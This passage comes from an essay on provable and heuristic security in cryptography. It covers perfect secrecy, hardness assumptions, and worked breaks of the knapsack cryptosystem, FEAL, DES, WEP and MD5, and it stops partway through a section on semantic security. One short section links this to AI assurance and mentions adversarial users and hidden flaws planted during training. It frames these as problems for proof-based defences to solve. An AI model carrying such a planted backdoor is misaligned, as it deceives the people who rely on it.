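# Provable and heuristic security in cryptography, and what they suggest about proofs of AI safety

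## What it means to call a cipher secure

Cryptography is the study of mathematical methods for keeping messages private and checking who sent them. Banks, websites and armies depend on these methods and need some reason to believe that they work. Cryptographers give two main kinds of reason. The first, called heuristic security, is that skilled people have tried to break a system and failed. The second, called provable security, is a theorem that ties breaking the system to solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve. Cryptographers still disagree about how much each is worth, and some researchers who want evidence that AI systems are safe now look to that disagreement for guidance.

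### Keys, ciphertexts and signatures

Two people who want to write to each other privately can agree beforehand on a key, a piece of secret data. The sender uses the key to turn the readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled version, the ciphertext, and the receiver uses the same key to turn it back. The method of scrambling is called a cipher. In a Caesar cipher, for example, the sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key.

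Agreeing on keys beforehand is a burden in a large network. A thousand users form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would need its own key, delivered by courier or some other safe route. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed public-key encryption to avoid this problem. Each user has a public key, which anyone may look up and use to encrypt messages, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt them. This works only if nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

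Diffie and Hellman also described the digital signature. The owner of a private key uses it to compute a value from a message. Anyone can check this value with the public key, but only the owner could have produced it. Stinson and Paterson's textbook chapter *Introduction to Cryptography* describes a common use in software updates, where a computer checks the signature to make sure the update comes from the same source as the original program. Most signature methods handle only short messages, so the signer first applies a hash function, a public procedure without a key that compresses a message of any length into a short, random-looking digest. Finding two messages with the same digest has to be infeasible, because a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

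### The adversary

A cipher that is safe from one attacker may be useless against another, so cryptographers begin by specifying the attacker's goal, access, and computing power. They call this attacker the adversary.

Diffie and Hellman classified attacks by what the adversary has access to. The weakest adversary sees only ciphertexts. A stronger one also has some of the matching plaintexts, as when a company encrypts a press release and publishes it a week later. The strongest can choose plaintexts and see how they encrypt. In an early example, military radars sent a challenge to approaching aircraft, and friendly aircraft encrypted the challenge and sent it back. When those aircraft flew over enemy territory, the enemy could send its own challenges and collect the replies. Diffie and Hellman advised judging ciphers against the stronger adversaries, partly because this exposes weak designs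 sooner.

The adversary's goal can be very modest. Lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 4108 / SEC 5101* (2026), a cryptography course, describe a game in which the adversary picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and guesses which it was. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. Cryptographers call the cipher insecure if the adversary can beat that rate by more than a tiny margin, and the notes give 2⁻¹²⁷ as an example of such a margin. The standard is strict because small weaknesses often grow into complete breaks.

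The adversary also knows how the cipher works. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883 (listed in Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). Under the second rule, which cryptographers still call Kerckhoffs's principle, the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Only the key should need to be secret. Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) and called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic".

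The principle also has practical arguments in its favor. A leaked key is easy to replace, but if the design leaks, someone has to invent a new cipher. Hiding the design also gains little. The Ottawa notes point out that two people who want to double the shift in their Caesar cipher at every fifth letter can write that instruction into the key. Outsiders can also look for flaws in a design only if they can read it. The principle requires a cipher to stay secure if its design is published, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it, as Mike Rosulek's textbook chapter *Unconditional Cryptography*, from *The Joy of Cryptography*, makes clear.

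### Security levels in bits

An adversary who knows the cipher can try every key in turn, so there must be too many keys for this to be practical. A key of n bits (binary digits) can take 2ⁿ values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

Suppose the adversary's machines test a trillion (10¹²) keys per second. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and the machines can test them all in 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and testing them all would take roughly 10¹⁹ years, or several hundred million times the age of the universe. With a million times as many machines, the search would still take about 10¹³ years.

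Cryptographers also measure the strength of whole systems in bits. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's security strength as S bits if breaking it should take roughly 2 to the power S basic operations. This can be far lower than the length of the key. RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, and factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility. NIST therefore recommends a 3,072-bit number for 128 bits of security, according to the table in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*.

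A large number of keys can also be misleading. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter by another according to a scrambled alphabet, has about 2⁸⁸ keys, and trying them all would take the machines above nearly 13 million years. But common letters stay common after the substitution, so an analyst can use letter frequencies to break the cipher with pencil and paper. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of ciphertext are enough to determine the solution. The security level has to reflect the best attack, which in practice means the best attack anyone has found so far, so a new idea can lower it suddenly.

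### Unconditional proof: the one-time pad

A claim that a system is secure can rest on an unconditional proof, on a proof that depends on an unproved assumption, or on a record of failed attacks. The one-time pad, which dates from the 1920s, has an unconditional proof. Its key is a string of random letters as long as the message. The sender adds the key to the message letter by letter and never reuses the key.

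The proof is easiest to follow for a message of one letter. Each letter has a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25. The key is a number from 0 to 25, each equally likely. The sender encrypts the plaintext letter by adding the key to its number, going back to A after Z. The adversary intercepts the letter Y, which is 24. The table shows four of the 26 plaintexts that could have produced it, with the English letter frequencies that Shannon used.

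| Possible plaintext | Key that turns it into Y | Chance of that key | Probability before interception | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (4) | 20 | 1/26 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| L (11) | 13 | 1/26 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| R (17) | 7 | 1/26 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Z (25) | 25 | 1/26 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For every letter exactly one key leads to Y, and all keys are equally likely. Each plaintext therefore had the same chance, 1/26, of producing the Y. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a plaintext M once Y has appeared is

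P(M | Y) = P(M) × P(Y | M) / P(Y) = P(M) × (1/26) / (1/26) = P(M).

The intercepted letter is equally likely whatever the plaintext, so the adversary learns nothing about the plaintext from it. E is still a better guess than Z, but only because E is more common in English. Shannon called this property perfect secrecy. More computing power doesn't help the adversary, since trying all 26 keys gives all 26 letters.

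Longer messages work the same way. The Ottawa notes give a 56-letter ciphertext that one key decrypts to a line about Lady Catherine and another decrypts to a line about a father who wants a letter read aloud, and nothing in the ciphertext favours either reading.

Perfect secrecy requires a long key. Shannon showed what happens when the key is too short by applying a single Caesar shift to a passage from a book opened at random. After seeing one letter of the ciphertext, the adversary knew nothing new. After three letters, four decipherments were still reasonably likely, after four letters two were, and after five only the right one was. A counting argument shows that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as possible messages. A given key can decrypt a given ciphertext to only one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some messages could not have produced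 the ciphertext, and an adversary with enough time can rule them out.

Perfect secrecy is impractical for most purposes because the key must be at least as long as the message. Someone who wants to send a gigabyte in secret must first deliver a gigabyte of key in secret. Shannon thought perfect systems were suitable for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or when there are few possible messages, such as yes or no. Users who reuse a key lose the guarantee, because subtracting two ciphertexts made with the same key removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. According to Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* (2013), someone on the Soviet side began to reuse keys during the Cold War, and Western codebreakers read about 3,000 top-secret messages as a result.

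Even someone who uses a cipher correctly gets only the protection that the theorem covers. In Shannon's yes-or-no example, the sender encrypts the message as a single 0 or 1. An adversary who flips that digit in transit reverses the answer without learning what it was, so the receiver is deceived even though secrecy is still perfect. Rosulek's chapter makes the general point that a security proof holds only within one specific attack scenario.

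### Conditional proof: why public-key systems need an assumption

No public-key system can be as secure as the one-time pad because, as Diffie and Hellman explained in 1976, the public key determines the private key. An adversary with unlimited time could try possible private keys until one fitted. A designer can only hope that this search takes too long and that no shortcut exists. Ordinary ciphers with short keys are in the same position.

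Nobody knows how to prove that there is no shortcut, and the obstacle is the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only as a polynomial of the input's length. NP is, roughly, the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Diffie and Hellman observed that breaking a practical cipher is never harder than NP, because anyone who guesses the key can check the guess by running the cipher. If P equalled NP, there would therefore be an efficient way to find the key. An unconditional proof that a public-key system resists every efficient attack would thus also prove that P and NP differ.

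A cipher needs problem instances that are hard nearly every time, so proving that a problem is hard in its worst cases would not be enough to show that a cipher based on it is secure. Diffie and Hellman discussed the knapsack problem, in which you are given a list of numbers and a total and must find which of the numbers add up to that total. This seems very hard for some lists, but it is trivial for the list 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because writing the total in binary gives the answer.

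Designers therefore pick a problem that has resisted solution and assume that it is hard, which is called a hardness assumption. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT, give several examples, including finding the exponent x from the remainder of gˣ after division by a known prime, and finding a cube root modulo the product of two unknown primes. For some systems the designer can then prove, by an argument called a reduction, that any adversary of a defined kind who breaks the system could also solve the problem. Either the system is secure or someone has made progress on a famous mathematical problem. The lecture quotes the cryptographer Silvio Micali's comment, "Either way, science wins", but a break could still expose the messages of people who relied on the assumption.

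### The record of failed attacks

Mathematical arguments for the security of ciphers once had a bad reputation. Diffie and Hellman write that in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, advocates of a cipher often argued that it was secure because it had an astronomical number of keys. Even the algebraist Girolamo Cardano made this mistake. Cryptanalysts kept breaking these ciphers, and by Kerckhoffs's time the accepted test was an attack by skilled cryptanalysts under conditions that favoured them.

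Almost any cipher looks convincing to its designer, because even simple scrambling produces a meaningless jumble. Critics then have to find an actual attack to show that it is weak. A cipher that has gone unbroken for twenty years may be strong, or few capable people may have had a reason to break it. Its survival is stronger evidence of security when the design is public and good attackers have had every advantage.

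Conditional proofs also depend on a record of failed attempts. Cryptographers believe that factoring is hard because many able people have looked for a fast method and have not found one. A good theorem lets analysts concentrate on one well-known problem. Their failures to solve it give more reason to trust every system built on it, but a success would expose all of those systems. Diffie and Hellman hoped in 1976 that the new theory of computation would restore proof as the best way to certify a cipher.

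### Why AI researchers take an interest

AI assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that an AI system will behave acceptably, faces a related problem. Users try to trick these systems, and whoever trains one may plant a hidden flaw in it, so ordinary testing can miss what a determined opponent would find. Cryptographers have dealt with such opponents for decades, using both theorems and records of attacks as evidence of security. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying cryptography's procedure to machine learning: define the task, describe the adversary, define what would count as trustworthy, and prove that a solution meets the definition if a stated assumption holds. They also tell their students to expect different goals, different adversaries and new hard problems in machine learning, which has so far relied mainly on experiment.

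## Ciphers designed by expert judgment, and how they were broken (1970s to 2000s)

Most ciphers used between the 1970s and the early 2000s had no security proof. Their designers combined operations that seemed hard to undo and checked the result against the attacks they knew. Many of these designs failed within a few years. Cryptanalysts have attacked the structures of two of them, the American government standards DES and AES, for decades with little practical success.

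### The Merkle-Hellman knapsack

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key system based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The best general method at the time took about 2 to the power n/2 steps for a list of n numbers, or about 2⁵⁰ for a list of 100.

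The intended receiver has to solve the problem too, so they start from an easy list and disguise it. A list is easy if each number is larger than the sum of the numbers before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To disguise this list, the receiver picks a modulus larger than its sum, say 61, and a multiplier, say 17. The receiver then multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61. For example, 7 times 17 is 119, which leaves a remainder of 58. The whole list becomes 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which the receiver publishes as the public key.

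To send the bits 01101, the sender adds the second, third and fifth public numbers: 51 + 58 + 22 = 131. The receiver undoes the disguise by multiplying by 18 and taking the remainder after division by 61. This works because 17 × 18 = 306, which leaves a remainder of 1. Here, 131 × 18 = 2,358, which leaves 40. The receiver then works down the easy list from the largest number. The total must include 30, since the smaller numbers add up to only 26. The remaining 10 is too small to include 14 but must include 7, which leaves 3. So 40 = 3 + 7 + 30, and the message is 01101.

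An eavesdropper sees only 131 and the public list. A list of five numbers has 32 combinations to try, but with 100 numbers the problem looked hopeless. The system was also more than 100 times faster than RSA, according to Odlyzko's survey *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*.

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, announced an attack in the spring of 1982. He used the fact that the disguise leaves a trace of the easy list. Multiplying a public number by 18 gives a multiple of 61 plus the private number, for example 34 × 18 = 10 × 61 + 2. Dividing both sides by 34 × 61 gives

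18/61 = 10/34 + 2/(34 × 61).

The last term is tiny because the private number 2 is small, so 10/34 is very close to 18/61. The other numbers also give fractions close to 18/61, though not as close.

| Public number | Multiple of 61 | Multiple ÷ public number | Private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 0.2941 | 2 |
| 51 | 15 | 0.2941 | 3 |
| 58 | 17 | 0.2931 | 7 |
| 55 | 16 | 0.2909 | 14 |
| 22 | 6 | 0.2727 | 30 |

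(18/61 = 0.2951)

The attacker knows only the first column, but also knows that some whole numbers make the fractions for the smallest private numbers almost equal. In a full-size system with n numbers, these fractions agree to within about 2 to the power −3n, so closely that usually only one set of whole numbers fits. Shamir found the set with Hendrik Lenstra's method for solving inequalities in whole numbers, which is fast when there are few unknowns. The real system also shuffles the public list, but the attacker needs only the entries for about five of the smallest private numbers and can try every choice of five.

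The attacker can use any fraction close enough to 18/61, such as 23/78, in place of the original numbers. Multiplying the public list by 23 and taking remainders after division by 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is another easy list. The same steps turn the ciphertext 131 into 49 = 3 + 8 + 38, so the attacker reads 01101.

In August 1982 *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had solved the general knapsack problem. Lenstra corrected the magazine in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, explaining that Shamir had solved only the special kind with a hidden easy list and that the general problem still appeared intractable. The system was therefore broken without a solution to the general problem. Shamir had earlier argued, in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, that under certain assumptions finding the hidden structure was as difficult as solving general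 knapsacks. Presumably those assumptions did not hold for the version he broke.

Merkle and Hellman had also proposed repeating the disguise several times with different multipliers, but Ernest Brickell broke that version too. Other attacks solved many knapsacks with large numbers, including ones with no hidden structure. Odlyzko writes that specialists had distrusted knapsack systems from the start, because it was easy to build one that looked attractive but was insecure. One warning sign was that an eavesdropper could always learn one bit about the message by checking which public numbers were odd, though nobody turned that bit into an attack.

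### Differential cryptanalysis

Ciphers with a shared secret key usually work in rounds. Each round mixes in some key bits, replaces small groups of bits according to a fixed table called an S-box, and rearranges the result. The mixing uses exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

Eli Biham and Shamir developed differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. The attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts with a chosen difference and studies the differences between the ciphertexts. This helps because XORing both plaintexts with the same key K does not change their difference: (P ⊕ K) ⊕ (P′ ⊕ K) = P ⊕ P′.

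A four-bit cipher is enough to show how this exposes a key. It encrypts a plaintext P as S(P ⊕ K) ⊕ L, where K and L are secret four-bit keys and S is the following S-box, which Heys's *A Tutorial on Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis* takes from DES.

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
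| 5 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 15 | 7 |

Suppose the attacker asks for the encryptions of 0000, 0100 and 1011 and receives 1100, 1111 and 1011. The first two plaintexts differ by 0100 and their ciphertexts differ by 0011. The key L cancels out of the ciphertext difference, so the S-box's outputs also differ by 0011. In the S-box's table, the only inputs that differ by 0100 and give outputs that differ by 0011 are 9 and 13. The first plaintext is 0000, so its input to the S-box is K itself, and K must be 9 or 13.

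The first and third plaintexts differ by 1011, and their ciphertexts differ by 0111. Only the S-box inputs 2 and 9 give both differences, so K is 9, or 1001 in binary. The S-box turns 9 into 10, or 1010 in binary, so L is 1010 ⊕ 1100 = 0110. The attack found both keys using three encryptions, whereas a search might have had to try 256 combinations.

With more rounds, the attacker can't see the differences in the middle but can predict them with some probability. In the same S-box, an input difference of 1011 leads to an output difference of 0010 for 8 of the 16 inputs. Heys chains four such steps through the first three rounds of a four-round, 16-bit cipher. Their probabilities are 8/16, 6/16, 6/16 and 6/16, so the whole pattern should occur in 27 of 1,024 pairs, or 2.6%. The attacker then tries all 256 values for eight bits of the last key, undoing the last round with each and counting how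 often the predicted difference appears. In Heys's simulation with 5,000 pairs, the difference appeared in 2.4% of them with the correct value and less often with every other value.

### FEAL

FEAL was a real product that proved vulnerable to this technique. Akihiro Shimizu and Shoji Miyaguchi of the Japanese telephone company NTT published the cipher in 1987. They wanted it to run fast on small processors, and they described its early versions as better than DES in several respects.

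FEAL's only protection against differential cryptanalysis was the addition of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, with sums that wrap around at 256. Flipping the top bit of a byte is the same as adding 128. If an attacker flips the top bit of both numbers in a sum, the changes add up to 256 and the result stays the same. Some differences therefore pass through parts of FEAL with certainty. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, Biham and Shamir (1991) found a pattern of differences across six rounds of the eight-round version that holds for one pair of inputs in 128.

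The designers answered the first two breaks with new versions.

| Version | Change | What attackers needed |
|---|---|---|
| FEAL-4 | Original, four rounds | 100 to 10,000 chosen plaintexts (Bert den Boer, 1988); later five known plaintexts |
| FEAL-8 | Eight rounds | 2,000 chosen plaintexts (1991); about 128 (1993) |
| FEAL-N | Any even number of rounds | About 2²⁹ chosen plaintexts for 16 rounds and 2⁴⁵ for 24; faster than trying every key for up to 31 rounds |
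| FEAL-NX | 128-bit key | The same as FEAL-N |

The longer key made no difference because the attack finds the values that the cipher mixes in at each round, regardless of how the cipher derived them from the key. More rounds helped, but each one made FEAL slower, and speed had been the reason to choose it.

### DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer, since a thief who recorded the message authorising a payment could send it repeatedly. IBM's team had a design by about 1974, after technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts blocks of 64 bits in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key.

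IBM published DES but not the reasons behind the design of its S-boxes, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir's 1993 book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, gave evidence against this. It reports that a personal computer could break an eight-round version of DES in less than two minutes, but that breaking the full 16 rounds required about 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts. Their attack on the full cipher was the first published one that took less work than trying keys one by one. Almost any change to DES made it weaker. Putting the same eight S-boxes in a different order could reduce the number of plaintexts needed to 2³⁸, and DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break.

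Shortly before the book went to press, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) lists the design rules. For instance, if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, so that differences spread. And of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than 8 may produce the same output difference. IBM had kept this secret after discussions with the NSA, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened the United States' advantage in cryptography.

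The figure of 2⁴⁷ shows how well the rules worked. The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found repeats every two rounds and survives each repetition about once in 234 tries. Their attack needs it to survive six repetitions, which happens about once in 234⁶ tries, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, a little more than 2⁴⁷. The 2⁴⁷ plaintexts are eight bytes each, so the attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. Coppersmith considered this much harder than performing an equal number of operations on the attacker's own computers, and called the attack infeasible.

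In January 1994 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi presented a better attack, linear cryptanalysis. The attacker looks for sums of plaintext, ciphertext and key bits that come out as 0 noticeably more or less than half the time. In the S-box above, for example, the XOR of the last two input bits equals the XOR of the first and last output bits for only 2 of the 16 inputs. A good S-box would come close to 8. The attacker chains such relations through the cipher, but the deviation from one half shrinks at every step. If n independent relations have deviations ε₁ to εₙ, the combined relation deviates by

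ε = 2ⁿ⁻¹ × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

Four relations that each hold three quarters of the time (ε = 1/4) combine into one whose probability differs from one half by 8 × 1/256 = 1/32. With enough plaintexts, an attacker can recover key bits from even a much smaller deviation.

Matsui's attack needed about 2⁴³ plaintexts with their ciphertexts, but the attacker did not have to choose the plaintexts. According to Schneier's message *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES* (1994), the attack took 50 days on 12 workstations. IBM's team had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a sum of input bits, which helped DES resist the attack. As far as Coppersmith could remember, they had no such rule for combinations of output bits, and one would have made DES more resistant. Coppersmith still thought that trying every key was much easier than collecting so much text from the victim.

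Key search ended DES. Its 56-bit key length had been controversial from the start, and in the 1970s Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try all the keys in about a day, at $5,000 per key found. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The cipher's structure was still good enough that banks and others kept using DES, applying it three times in a row with two or three keys.

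A longer key alone would not have made DES proportionally stronger. Biham and Shamir studied a variant with an independent key for each round, 768 bits in total, and found an attack that takes about 2⁶¹ steps.

### RC4 and MD5

Ron Rivest, another inventor of RSA, designed the cipher RC4 in 1987. His company kept it secret until someone leaked it in 1994. RC4 turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bytes, which the sender XORs with the message. It became the most widely used stream cipher in software. Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the security system in the 1997 standard for wireless networks, relied on it.

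Encrypting two messages with the same stream would expose the difference between them, as with a reused one-time pad. WEP therefore put a changing number in front of its fixed secret key for each packet and sent that number unencrypted. In *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001) showed that this made WEP completely insecure.

RC4 begins by shuffling a table of 256 entries, using one byte of the key at each step. The first bytes of the key are public, so an eavesdropper can reproduce the first steps of the shuffle. For certain public values, the next step moves an entry that depends on the first secret byte into a place where it determines the first byte of the stream. Later steps usually disturb the relevant entries, but about 5% of the time they don't. The eavesdropper can work out the first byte of the stream because the first byte of the message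 is often predictable. Each packet with suitable public values then suggests a value for the secret byte. The right value comes up about 5% of the time, and each wrong value only about 0.4% of the time, so the right one stands out after enough packets. The eavesdropper can then use it to find the next secret byte in the same way.

The attack finds the key one byte at a time, so doubling the key's length only doubles the work. On 6 August 2001, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin reported in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP* that, with the administrator's permission, they had recovered the 128-bit key of a working network just by listening to its traffic.

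WEP's designers had misused a cipher that still looked strong in other respects. The best known attack on RC4's stream generator took more than 2⁷⁰⁰ steps. SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, also used RC4, but it hashed the secret key and the public value first, so the attack on WEP did not apply to it.

In 1991 Rivest also designed MD5, a hash function with 128-bit digests. Hashing about 2⁶⁴ random messages is enough to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same digest, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. Rivest intended that no attack would be faster. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's main component, though only from a starting value that MD5 does not use. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions in MD5 itself, which took about an hour to find on a large computer.

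Their method was a form of differential cryptanalysis. They chose a difference between two messages that could cancel out by the end of the computation. A hash function has no secret key, so they could also adjust the messages to make the early steps behave as they wanted. Many systems kept using MD5. In 2008 researchers used a collision to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

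### The AES competition

NIST, the successor to the agency that had adopted DES, held a public competition to replace the cipher. In 1998 it accepted 15 candidates from teams around the world and invited everyone, including the rival teams, to attack them. At the first meeting, cryptographers found a weakness in how Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, fed key bits into the encryption. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

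AES has no reduction to a famous mathematical problem, but Daemen and Rijmen could prove limits on the patterns used in the attacks that had weakened earlier ciphers. They chose an S-box in which any given input difference leads to any given output difference with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. They then designed the mixing so that every pattern of differences passes through at least 25 S-boxes in any four rounds. If the steps are independent, no single pattern can survive four of the cipher's ten or more rounds with a probability above 2⁻¹⁵⁰. A block has 128 bits, so there are only 2¹²⁸ possible plaintexts, far too few to expect even one pair that follows the pattern. The same count of S-boxes keeps the probability of a linear relation within about 2⁻⁷⁶ of one half.

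Heys cautions that such results are not complete proofs of security, even against linear attacks. The steps aren't really independent. Many weak patterns that begin and end in the same place can also combine into a stronger one, so a limit on each pattern does not strictly limit the total. Heys notes that the approximation works well for many ciphers. A larger gap is that the argument covers only the attacks the designers considered. In a reduction, by contrast, the adversary can use any method within the stated limits, including ones nobody has invented.

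So far the missing reduction hasn't mattered in practice. AES protects most encrypted internet traffic and stored data. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov and colleagues found an attack on the full cipher, but it finds a 128-bit key only about four times faster than trying every key. The 2026 result on AES concerns a version with fewer rounds.

### How much does survival prove?

DES and AES are famous partly because they survived, so judging expert design by them alone would be misleading. Nobody has a complete count of the failures, because many designs disappear before anyone studies them and proprietary ones may be broken without the public hearing of it.

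In their book, Biham and Shamir applied differential cryptanalysis to DES and to eight other designs or families. For four of the eight, a personal computer was enough to break a version that the designer had proposed. These were GDES, a faster variant of DES, which they broke in a fifth of a second with six chosen plaintexts; FEAL; a 16-round version of Ralph Merkle's cipher Khafre; and the two-pass version of his hash function Snefru. The other four did better. For instance, the attack on the cipher LOKI, which has 16 rounds, was faster than key search only on versions with at most 11. Half the designs failed badly, but they are not a fair sample, since Biham and Shamir had reason to pick targets on which their technique would work.

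The AES contest doesn't give a failure rate either. Fourteen of the 15 candidates lost, but four of those were finalists that nobody had broken. By 1998 designers had learned from the previous decade's failures, and many had built their ciphers to resist differential and linear attacks. *Linear Cryptanalysis of FEAL 8X* (Carmeli and Biham, 2014) credits FEAL with inspiring both techniques.

This history suggests that a new design by competent people had a considerable chance of failing soon after publication, and that a design that had already withstood several years of serious public attack was much less likely to fail. Designers tend to test against the attacks they know, while outsiders try other ideas and gain a reputation by breaking the design. Outsiders have less reason to attack an obscure design, though a prize can help, such as the $1,000 that Merkle offered for a collision in Snefru.

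We also learn little from public attacks about what secret agencies know. When NTT published FEAL in 1987, IBM's designers and the NSA had known about differential cryptanalysis for 13 years. Either could probably have broken FEAL at once, though no attack had been published. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known. He declined to answer, but said he believed DES was still viable.

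## Security by reduction to a hard problem (1979 to 2001)

The designers of DES and AES could argue only that their ciphers resisted the attacks they knew about. Rabin (1979) gave a stronger kind of argument for a public-key system in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proving that anyone who could break the system by any method could also factor large numbers. Over the next two decades other cryptographers developed this idea into a general method, and by the late 1990s it was shaping the standards used by web browsers.

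### Rabin's system

A user of Rabin's system publishes a number n and keeps its two large prime factors private. In the simplest version, a sender encrypts a number by squaring it and taking the remainder after division by n. The receiver can use the primes to take the square root. To sign a message, the owner of the primes takes the square root of a number computed from the message, and anyone can check the signature by squaring it.

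Rabin showed that an attacker who has a program for finding square roots modulo n, one that works without n's prime factors, can use it to find those factors. Suppose n = 77 and the attacker does not know that 77 is 7 × 11.

1. Pick a random number, say 10, and square it. Dividing 100 by 77 leaves 23.
2. Give the program 23 and keep the 10 secret. Suppose it returns 45. This is a correct root, because 45² = 2,025 = 26 × 77 + 23.
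3. Subtract one root from the other: 45 − 10 = 35.
4. Compute the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77. It is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11.

The method works because 45² − 10² = 35 × 55 is a multiple of 77, although neither 35 nor 55 is. One of the primes must therefore divide 35 and the other 55. Computers find greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77, and two of them are no help.

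| Root returned | Root minus 10 | Greatest common divisor with 77 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 77 | Nothing learned |
| 32 | 22 | 11 | Factor found |
| 45 | 35 | 7 | Factor found |
| 67 | 57 | 1 | Nothing learned |

The program's output doesn't depend on which root was the starting number, so it returns a useful root half the time, and factoring n takes two tries on average. If the program needs F(n) steps to find a root, Rabin's method factors n in about 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. Finding roots therefore can't be much easier than factoring.

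The proof also covers programs that usually fail. If a program finds roots for only one number in a thousand, the method keeps trying new random squares and takes about 2,000 × F(n) steps. Rabin thought this mattered commercially, because an adversary who could forge signatures on even one percent of messages could use a computer to search through payment instructions until it found one he could sign.

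Rabin had no such proof for RSA, which was a year old. Anyone who can factor the RSA modulus can decrypt RSA messages, but someone might be able to decrypt them without factoring it.

### The same steps as an attack

Rabin's method needs something that returns square roots, and the owner of the private key can do this. An attacker can square 10, send the result to the owner as a ciphertext to decrypt or a message to sign, and receive 45. The attacker then computes the private key in the same way as before. The steps that prove the system secure against an attacker with only the public key therefore also let an attacker who can obtain decryptions break it.

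Rabin noticed the danger for signatures and suggested that the signer add a random suffix of, say, 60 bits to each message and hash the result before taking the root, so that an attacker can't choose the number whose root the signer reveals. But Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, pointed out that the proof no longer works with this change. The factoring method needs roots of numbers that somebody else has picked, and a forger who can sign messages in the modified system no longer supplies them.

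Ron Rivest noticed that the difficulty seemed general. Suppose a proof gives a procedure that factors n by calling on a forger several times. An attacker can run the same procedure, ask the real signer for a signature each time the procedure calls on the forger, and so obtain the factors. It seemed to follow that a signature system could have a proof based on factoring or could resist an attacker who obtains signatures, but not both. Hugh Williams published the argument in 1980, and specialists believed it for several years.

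### Semantic security

Rabin had proved that recovering a whole message was hard. Users need more, because an adversary may want only one fact in the message or may already have a short list of guesses. With n = 77, suppose the adversary believes the message is 10 or 12. Squaring both gives 23 and 67, and comparing these with the ciphertext shows which message was sent. The same attack works against any public-key system that always encrypts a message in the same way.

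In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter goal called semantic security. It requires that seeing a ciphertext give an adversary almost no help in efficiently working out anything about the message. They showed that this is equivalent to the adversary winning the two-message guessing game described earlier no more than about half the time. A system can meet this standard only if it uses fresh randomness in each encryption, so that one message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts.

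Later cryptographers strengthened the game to cover adversaries who can obtain decryptions. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* describes the version most of them came to accept. Its two players are an adversary and a challenger who operates the system honestly.

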